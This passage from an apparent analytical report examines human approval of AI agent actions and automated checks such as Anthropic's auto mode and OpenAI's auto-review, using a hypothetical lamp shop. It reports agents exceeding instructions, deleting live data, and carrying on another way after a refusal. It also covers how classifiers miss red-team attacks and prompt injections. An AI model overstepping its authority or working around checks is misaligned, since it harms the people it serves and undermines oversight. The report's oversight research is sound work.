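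There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to email. Anthropic ran the study and published it to justify replacing most prompts with its own product, so it had an interest in a low figure for people. The testers had no project or customers of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

Another difference is that the testers had to judge shell commands, while the owner reads plain English about a business she knows well. Anthropic argues that approving a command requires expertise that an office worker may not have. Email should be easier to review in that respect, but its errors are harder to notice. The planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, whereas a price of $45 looks no more suspicious than one of $52.

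### Doctors reading AI drafts

The closest evidence on messages comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

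Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained errors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Five flagged the faulty reply about a child.

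Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft and left the error in place. An employer who looks at how often reviewers edit drafts could therefore overestimate how well they catch errors. A doctor can soften a greeting without checking the diagnosis, and the shop's owner can reword a message without noticing that the delivery date is wrong.

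In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but every doctor saw the same share of errors, so the study couldn't test it. The sample was also small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Still, the results from these doctors, who were reading messages in their own field, give some support to the assumption that the shop's owner spots one material error in three.

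In practice, clinicians do filter out some of the bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. An automated system found 0.27 errors per draft in the ones they used and 0.69 in the ones they discarded. A few errors of omission were more common in the drafts they used. For example, failing to send a patient for more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more frequent. That difference amounts to one or two of the 132 drafts, so it is weak evidence. It is consistent with the case of the sick child, where the main fault was something the draft left out, which a reviewer could not notice by reading only the reply.

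These drafts have also saved less time than one might expect. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and saved time inconsistently. In one live study summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

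A question about a lamp takes less thought than one about a child's symptoms, so the shop can expect to do better. But the hypothetical figures of 40 seconds to review a reply and 4 minutes to write one probably overstate the time the agent saves when the reviewer must open records to check the answer.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding something when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, raised the concern for tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In their experiment, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

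People searching images for a target tend to stop looking sooner after a long run of empty images, and they may also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses are slips of the hand, in which observers press "nothing here" again out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that slips explain much of the increase in misses when targets are rare, because misses fell when observers could correct their last response. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, allowing corrections didn't eliminate the increase, so slips are probably only part of the explanation.

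Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained officers also miss rare targets, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. In a game about airport screening, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

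None of these people were reading email, and spotting a wrong price differs from spotting a knife in a suitcase. But across the studies of approval, people also missed a larger share of problems when problems were rarer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and people who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of those. Four of the doctors' 18 drafts were faulty, and the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty ones. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and approved it 86% of the time. The tasks and people differed too much for this comparison to test the low-prevalence effect. Still, only 1% of the shop's replies contain a material error, so the owner has some reason to expect to miss a larger share of errors than the doctors did.

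Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, gets worse when errors are rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The agent's owner can change at least the task and the interface.

### What full review achieves in the lamp shop

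Reading all 600 replies takes the owner 6 hours 40 minutes a week, and it stops two of the six material errors only if the owner spots one in three. The two lower rates in the table come from Anthropic's testers.

| Share of errors she spots | Errors stopped per week | Reading time per error stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 2 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 13.6% | 0.8 | 8 hours 10 minutes |
| 5% | 0.3 | 22 hours 13 minutes |

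At the lowest rate, she would stop about one error every three weeks. Few people would keep reviewing every message for that, and an owner could reasonably decide it wasn't worth her time.

However, she would not know which row applied to her, because she sees only the errors she catches. If she corrects two replies in 600, the agent appears to be right 99.7% of the time, when it is actually right 99% of the time. If she catches none in a fortnight, it appears perfect. The less carefully she reads, the better the agent's record looks, so missing errors may lead her to check even less carefully.

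### Fewer prompts, with more time for each

The simplest remedy is to review only the 120 replies that state a price, promise a date or offer a refund. These contain five of the six errors, so about one reply in 24 has an error instead of one in 100, which should make errors a little easier to find. If she still spends 6 hours 40 minutes reviewing, she has 3 minutes 20 seconds for each reply, more than enough for the full check. Catching two of the five errors would match her result from skimming everything, and catching four would double it. The sixth error is among the other 480 replies, which would go out unread.

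The benefit disappears if she answers the remaining prompts as quickly as before. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action individually, and another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. A third wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

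The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. Yet the people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was running, and they often approved the action when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

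Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why this group approved more. It does show that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time. A ban is still safer than "ask" for anything the owner never wants done.

She can also approve a plan that covers many replies. On Monday morning the agent might propose to offer a replacement for each cracked lamp without asking for a return, quote $52 for a new one, and promise delivery no earlier than the following Monday. If it proposed $45 by mistake, she would have one good chance to catch the error instead of having to spot it in dozens of drafts. The rejection rate for coding plans suggests that she would read the plan more closely than the fortieth draft of the day.

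Approving a plan does not prevent every error, because the agent can still apply a sound plan to the wrong customer or depart from it in a reply. The owner's own mistakes also affect more messages. If she approves the wrong price on Monday, the agent will repeat it all week. Plans work best for groups of similar messages, and the owner will still need to review an unusual complaint individually.

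### What the prompt should show

Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. They gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four prompt designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. The plainest prompt gave a short description of the action. The next added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

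The last design used the same facts as the log but arranged them to help the reviewer decide. It quoted the original instruction, showed the exact action, and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in one place. For example, it might say that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the evidence behind this statement before deciding whether the effect broke the instruction.

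| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it well reduced harmful approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People with the fuller prompts took about twice as long as those with the plainest one, found the work more demanding and refused slightly more harmless requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the arranged prompt or the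 log.

Half of the requests the volunteers saw were also harmful, which would make almost anyone alert. The lamp shop's owner would probably miss more than a quarter of the errors even with the best of these prompts. Still, showing the relevant evidence instead of a bare description cut the misses by more than half, a larger effect than most attempts to improve human vigilance have achieved.

For the shop, a useful approval prompt would show the customer's question above the reply and the relevant line of the price list beside the price. Below them, it would give the commitment in plain words, such as "This reply promises a free lamp by Friday." It would also show the date of the price list, because if the agent quotes $45 from last year's list, showing that line without a date would make the wrong price look well supported.

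The evidence shown to the reviewer should come from software that records what the agent opened and did, because an agent that misread a price list is likely to describe its misreading confidently. Hossain and colleagues therefore leave the agent's account out of the approval prompt. They also tie each approval to the exact action the reviewer saw, so if the agent later changes the recipient or attaches another file, the reviewer has to check the message again.

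*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that prompts could show whether the user can undo an action. If the same grey box appears for applying a label and for sending a refund, the owner learns to treat them alike. The study also describes an interviewee who refused several requests and watched the agent carry on another way, without knowing whether it still respected the limit. If the owner refuses a refund, she doesn't want the agent to offer store credit a minute later. After a refusal, the agent should stop work on that message until she explains what she wants.

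Refusing should also be easy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, found that requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Someone who has to rewrite any reply she rejects has a reason to find it acceptable. The owner should be able to change $45 to $52 in the prompt and send the result. The experiment also found that people sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than people who favoured it, so if the shop has two possible reviewers, the more sceptical one may be the better choice.

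### Planting errors to keep the reviewer alert

Another remedy comes from airport security, where software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and alerts the screener as soon as she finds one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether a similar method helps people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. The students found more of these real targets when the researchers added 50 images with known targets and gave feedback after each one.

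In a second experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O, and the planted images helped most with whichever letter they showed more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted images drew the students' gaze towards features of that letter but didn't make them examine more of each image. If someone planted only wrong prices among the shop's drafts, the owner might get better at catching wrong prices but no better at catching unauthorised promises.

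Other attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including a forced delay before the observer can answer, so requiring a five-second wait before approving a message is unlikely to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Results for a second reviewer are mixed. In breast screening, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

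In the lamp shop, someone could add 30 faulty drafts to the week's 600 replies, using software that blocks the planted drafts from being sent. Reading them would take the owner 20 more minutes and would raise the share of faulty drafts from 1% to nearly 6%. Even if this didn't sharpen her attention, she could estimate how many errors she catches, which she can't do from ordinary review. If she caught 10 of the 30, she would know that she spots about one planted error in three, and she could stop assuming that an uneventful week meant the agent was accurate. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the planted errors resembled the agent's real ones.

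This setup is elaborate for a small shop. It makes more sense in a company where several people approve messages all day and a manager needs to know whether they are catching the bad ones.

### Where a costly mistake justifies the reading

Poor detection rates are a weak argument for removing approval from every action. Review can be worth the time even when the reviewer misses most errors, if each error is serious enough. Anthropic has published a case against routine prompts, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business depends on.

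If the owner values her time at $30 an hour, the 48 minutes she spends reading for each error she stops among the 120 replies cost $24. Quoting $45 instead of $52 for one lamp loses the shop $7, so on money alone that check isn't worth making. If a hotel orders 200 lamps, the same wrong price loses $1,400. Even if she spotted only 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, she would spend 5 hours 20 minutes reading for each error she stopped. That time would cost $160, still far less than $1,400.

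She could therefore relax her rule for small quotations and keep it for large ones, if the agent or its software can reliably separate them by quantity or total. These sums leave out some harms, such as the irritation of a customer who has to pay more than the shop promised, and an owner who cares about that may set a lower threshold.

Keeping approval for costly messages adds little protection if the reviewer still skims them. Her approval puts her name on the decision, and other people may be less careful because they believe someone has checked. But large orders are rare, perhaps three or four a week, so she has time to check each one properly. In two minutes, she can read the hotel's message, open the price list, and confirm the delivery date with the courier before she approves the reply.

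## Automated checks that replace the person's approval

The lamp shop's owner can spend two minutes on each of a few large orders, but not on each of 600 replies a week. AI companies now offer automated action checks that allow or block the rest. In tests on coding agents, these checks stopped far more dangerous actions than people did, but they are much less likely to stop a friendly reply that quotes the wrong price.

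### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second language model as a classifier to allow or block proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version for its coding agent. Claude Code can read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project this way, because programmers can review and reverse those edits. Actions covered by narrow permissions that the user has already granted skip the classifier too. Most other actions go through it, including shell commands and calls to outside services, which would include calls to an email connector.

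The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't get a deletion allowed by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It also removes tool outputs, such as the text of a web page, because they could contain a prompt injection. A separate safeguard scans these outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

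Anthropic found that the classifier got worse at judging unauthorised actions when it was also given the agent's explanations and tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier decides in up to two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking, and any action it allows runs immediately. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the full process blocked 0.4%. The second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. In 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process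 missed 17%.

If those rates applied to the lamp shop's 600 replies, the quick stage alone would hold up about 51 harmless ones a week, and the full process two or three. An owner facing 51 false alarms would soon start approving the held replies without reading them, so Anthropic's choice is sensible, but it makes the check weaker.

The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block, then checks whether the user authorised it. Anthropic instructs it to read authorisation narrowly. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the user never named that job and it could belong to someone else. By the same reasoning, "sort out the lamp complaints" wouldn't authorise a refund.

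Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and organisations can add their own bans.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the limit. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If it is running where nobody can answer, it stops. This is a useful safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something its user wouldn't want. False alarms alone would seldom trigger it. At a rate of 0.4%, the shop's agent would have to send about 5,000 replies, more than eight weeks' worth, before twenty were wrongly blocked.

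### OpenAI's auto-review and Duet's outgoing-message check

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox and asks permission to act outside it. Under auto-review, a second agent answers these requests after weighing the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

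In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for using a separate reviewer. Training rewards the main agent for completing tasks, which pushes it to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

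OpenAI calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent can reach the same files and services as before, and only requests that would have gone to a person, which can include calls to connected apps, go to the automated reviewer. If an owner had already allowed every reply, presumably no replies would be reviewed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore recommends keeping such exceptions narrow.

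OpenAI's published test results for auto-review concern Codex, so they are only a rough guide to the separate check it describes for Dots. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that built-in safeguards should pause or stop a dot if they detect malicious instructions. Some decisions remain with the person; for example, Ortiz reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature requires the user's approval to complete a purchase.

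In Claude Duet, one automated check tests whether each action matches what the user intended, and a separate classifier scans outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information, according to Help Net Security. Sending health or financial details requires the user's explicit consent, though an instruction to send them can count as consent. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and ask the user to approve the new version.

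This could help the lamp shop if, for example, a customer emails her card number and the agent forwards the whole thread to the courier to ask about a delivery. The owner might not scroll down far enough to see the number, but software can search the entire thread. Anthropic acknowledges that during the research preview the checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

### How well the checks perform

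The performance figures come from coding agents, and the companies that make the checks produced or commissioned them.

Professional testers in the experiment stopped only 13.6% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%). Its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked.

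By those counts, 110 commands got past both auto mode and the testers. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 that auto mode missed, a smaller share than they caught overall, perhaps because some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Having a tester review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. An attentive person might have caught more, but a second check by someone who is clicking through prompts adds very little.

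Every command in this comparison was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate on employees' ordinary work suggests that it doesn't block everything, although that rate comes from a separate test.

Auto mode did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases, missing about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that were conspicuous enough for someone to flag later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic writes that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

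The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

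Neither percentage measures how often agents cause harm, because the sample contains only sessions already flagged as suspicious. The comparison between them may also be biased in auto mode's favour. If a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group will include more sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage. The grading could also lower it if the grading model shares auto mode's known weakness of accepting insufficient evidence of consent, because it would then count some unauthorised actions as requested and leave them out.

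Users also choose their mode, and their choice may depend on the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. The gap still appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, so it is some evidence for auto mode. To show that the check caused the difference, Anthropic would have to assign users to modes at random.

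Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used a first set of successful attacks to improve the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

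The result on the unseen attacks matters most, because a developer can train a classifier to recognise particular attacks without making it better at recognising others. The 7% figure shouldn't worry or reassure an ordinary user much, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is little evidence that auto mode's check works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

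The same test shows a clearer benefit from OpenAI's auto-review. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attempts succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83% succeeded under auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results. All the attacks were tuned to an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them to the model in use might do better.

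OpenAI's own tests used synthetic cases as well. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and 99.3% of those that followed from prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when OpenAI includes destructive deletions and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of the additional misses weren't serious. They report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

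### From code to email

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most Claude apps. If the shop's owner keeps that default, a classifier decides whether each reply goes out, and she doesn't see the replies first. She can't judge from the test results how well the classifier will work for her, because they cover only Claude Code, and the check in Anthropic's other apps may work differently.

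A check built for code is hard to apply to email for two reasons. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats any destination outside the user's current project as a possible leak. Nearly all of the shop's email goes to outsiders, so a version for email has to tell ordinary customers from strangers. The classifier also relies on what the user has typed. A programmer gives new instructions throughout the day, but the shop's agent may work for weeks from one sentence that almost any reply would fit, such as "answer customers and keep the inbox tidy".

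Some satisfied users of auto mode don't rely on it for messages to other people. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, set it not to approve emails or Slack messages. When he is communicating with another person, he told Vorwerck, "I personally don't like Claude to just act on my behalf". Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out.

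Two people are too few to show what most users do. But Anthropic published the article to promote auto mode, so it had no reason to seek out customers who don't trust the check with their email.

### Harmful messages and incorrect ones

These checks mainly look for harmful actions, which leak, destroy or expose something, or go beyond what the user allowed. A reply the agent was allowed to send can still be incorrect, because it contains a false statement or doesn't answer the question. An incorrect reply can also be harmful, for example if it quotes a wrong price that costs a shop money. A reviewer can often spot a leak from the action itself, for instance from the recipient's address, but can find a false statement only by checking it against the facts.

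The table is based on the assumption that a check for email would receive the same material as Claude Code's classifier, namely the owner's instructions and the agent's tool calls.

| What the agent is about to do | What is wrong | Could the check notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward a complaint to an address the owner never mentioned | A stranger gets a customer's details | Probably, from the address |
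| Send a reply with a card number in it | Payment details leak | Probably, from the number |
| Send one offer to every past customer | A single mistake reaches hundreds of people | Probably, from the recipients |
| Quote $45 for a lamp | The lamp costs $52 | Only if the owner's instructions give the price |
| Promise a lamp by Friday | The courier comes on Monday | Only if the owner's instructions give the delivery day |
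| Explain the returns policy | The customer asked about something else | No, because it doesn't receive her message |
| Archive a complaint | The customer waits for an answer | No, for the same reason |

Anthropic acknowledges the limit behind the lower rows. If the user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Likewise, the outgoing message would be identical whether the agent read a delivery date of "Friday" on the courier's website or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limit in exchange for protection from prompt injection. The limit usually matters little for code, because uploading passwords to a stranger's server is dangerous whatever led to it, but for customer email the design withholds the facts a reviewer would most need.

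Another problem with archiving is that the severity scale Anthropic used to grade sessions gives a score of zero to a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace. Archiving is reversible, so the seven messages the agent wrongly archives each week would probably score close to zero, even if one came from the hotel that wants 200 lamps.

Duet's sensitive-information check wouldn't help with any of these errors, because "you'll have it by Friday" contains nothing sensitive.

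### When to rely on the check

An automated check is most useful against rare, serious harm. Suppose the agent sends 31,200 replies a year, and one of them would forward a customer's details to a stranger. An owner who approved every reply would have to notice that one. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. A check that works as well on the last request as on the first is far more likely to stop the leak, and it takes none of the owner's time.

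An owner who skims her approval prompts as the testers did would also lose little by giving them up. She would be better protected against leaks and would no longer spend time reading the prompts.

An owner who reads carefully could lose more by letting auto mode approve replies. If she gives the full two-minute check to the 120 replies that involve prices, dates or refunds, she might catch four of the five errors in them. If auto mode replaced her check, all five could go out. The coding results give no reason to expect it to stop any of them, because the dangerous commands in those tests have little in common with a wrong price.

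The check may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own models as both agent and checker, and models from one company may have learned to misread the same things. The misses that Anthropic examined could be an example, since the agent took a vague request as permission and the classifier then did too. Removing the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier, but it doesn't change how the classifier interprets the request. A model from another developer might interpret it differently, though Anthropic's results don't cover that.

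What happens after a check blocks an action matters more for email than for code. Coding agents usually look for another route, and in OpenAI's snapshot they found one after four of the seven refusals. An email agent that can't offer a refund might offer store credit instead, which the check might allow even though the owner wouldn't. Duet's practice of showing the user the revised message therefore suits customer email better.

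The owner can guard against some errors that a harm check misses. Since auto mode's classifier receives her instructions, she can write that a lamp costs $52 and that the agent must never promise delivery before Monday. The classifier could then check replies against those rules. An ordinary program is more dependable for prices. It can compare every figure in a reply with the price list and hold any reply that doesn't match. This would stop the $45 quotation every time, as long as the list is current.

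A second model could compare the reply with the customer's email and the shop's records. Because it would read the email, an instruction planted there could mislead it. The shop can limit that risk by letting this model hold replies but not release them. If an attacker fooled the model, the reply would still have to pass the harm check, which doesn't read the customer's text.

An automated check can also decide which messages the owner reviews. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype at Nuro that sent each action to a small model. The model approved the 90% that were routine and referred the sensitive ones to a person. With the same split, the shop's owner would receive 60 of the 600 replies, and giving each the full check would take her two hours a week. The sorting model would need examples from her own mail to recognise promises that look routine, such as "we'll put it right".

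## Watching, stopping and undoing

Approval prompts and automated checks deal with one action at a time. If the lamp shop's agent develops a fault at 11 p.m. that affects every reply, someone has to notice, stop the agent and repair what it has already done. Current products let owners monitor and interrupt an agent in several ways, but most of these require the owner to be awake and watching.

### Following the agent while it works

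A progress list shows what the agent has done and what it is doing now. According to the Austrian outlet News.at, Claude Duet's app lets users follow and redirect the work through such a list. The user has to open the app and compare the list with what should have happened. An entry such as "answered a question about delivery" looks the same whether the date in the reply was right or wrong, so users can tell more reliably from the list that an agent is stuck than that it has made a mistake.

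Users of Dots can also open the screen of the agent's cloud computer at any time, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026). Duet's users can't yet view its browser, NDTV Profit reports. Watching the screen takes as long as the work itself. If the agent spent a minute on each of its 600 replies, the owner would have to watch for ten hours a week, longer than the 6 hours 40 minutes she needs to read the finished replies. Exame's reporter found delegating less appealing when an urgent task meant staring at the screen until the agent finished. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, describes a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites. A user could supervise a five-minute payment this way, but not a mailbox all night.

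Alerts require less effort from her. Duet looks through the connected apps every few hours and contacts the user when something needs a decision. Since late October 2026, some American users of Dots have been able to get updates by text message, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026). But an agent can only raise an alert about a problem it detects, and an agent working from a wrong price of $45 for a lamp wouldn't report the error. A separate program could text the owner if the agent sends more than 15 replies in an hour, or none by noon. It couldn't check whether the replies were right, but it wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement. At night it would help only if she left her phone's sound on.

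An escalation takes more effort from the owner than an alert, because she has to read the message and make a decision. It fails if the agent doesn't realise that it is unsure. A question asked at midnight also waits until morning, which is harmless for a returns query but less so for a customer trying to cancel an order before the courier collects it. The agent should leave the customer's message unanswered until the owner replies, because escalating gives no protection if the agent treats the owner's silence as permission.

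A stop control works only if the person overseeing the agent knows that something is wrong and can reach the control. Summer Yue had none that worked from her phone. Stopping may also lose work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it promised that the agent would pick up where it left off after an interruption. Developers using other agents have had less success correcting them mid-task, and some stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. An agent that restarts while answering customer email can send duplicate replies unless it checks which customers it has already answered.

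Watching, stopping and undoing all get harder with several agents. OpenAI's Codex can run more than one agent on the same Mac and continue tasks for weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen*, and the company plans teams of dots. An owner with three agents can watch only one screen at a time, and one agent may ask a question while another is making a mistake. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a common arrangement in software in which a person stays nearby and can interrupt, but is mostly uninvolved. Because people need to sleep, they rely increasingly on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests. The shop has no comparable test to catch a polite reply that makes a false promise.

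### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The largest published study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code and, separately, the company's public API. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn takes about 45 seconds.

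Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. On this reading, their supervision is better targeted. The company argues that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

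The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, that people see less of what agents do. With prompts turned off, a person has to interrupt a mistake after it has begun, where a new user might have refused it in advance, so interruptions could rise even if people caught fewer mistakes overall. On Anthropic's developer interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, where a person might have more to correct. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes classified them as having human involvement when they had none. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* similarly reports low supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns by coding agents, although this is a vendor's own analysis.

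Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how many turns went wrong and how many of those the user stopped, and Anthropic did not measure either. It acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more input, and that the product's default steers newcomers towards approving each action. The experienced group is also unusual because it leaves out people who gave up on Claude Code after a bad week. Its members were heavy users too. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

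The two trends may also come from different people, since some of the extra interruptions may have come from experienced users who still approved every action. And people interrupt for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who had received enough help to continue alone.

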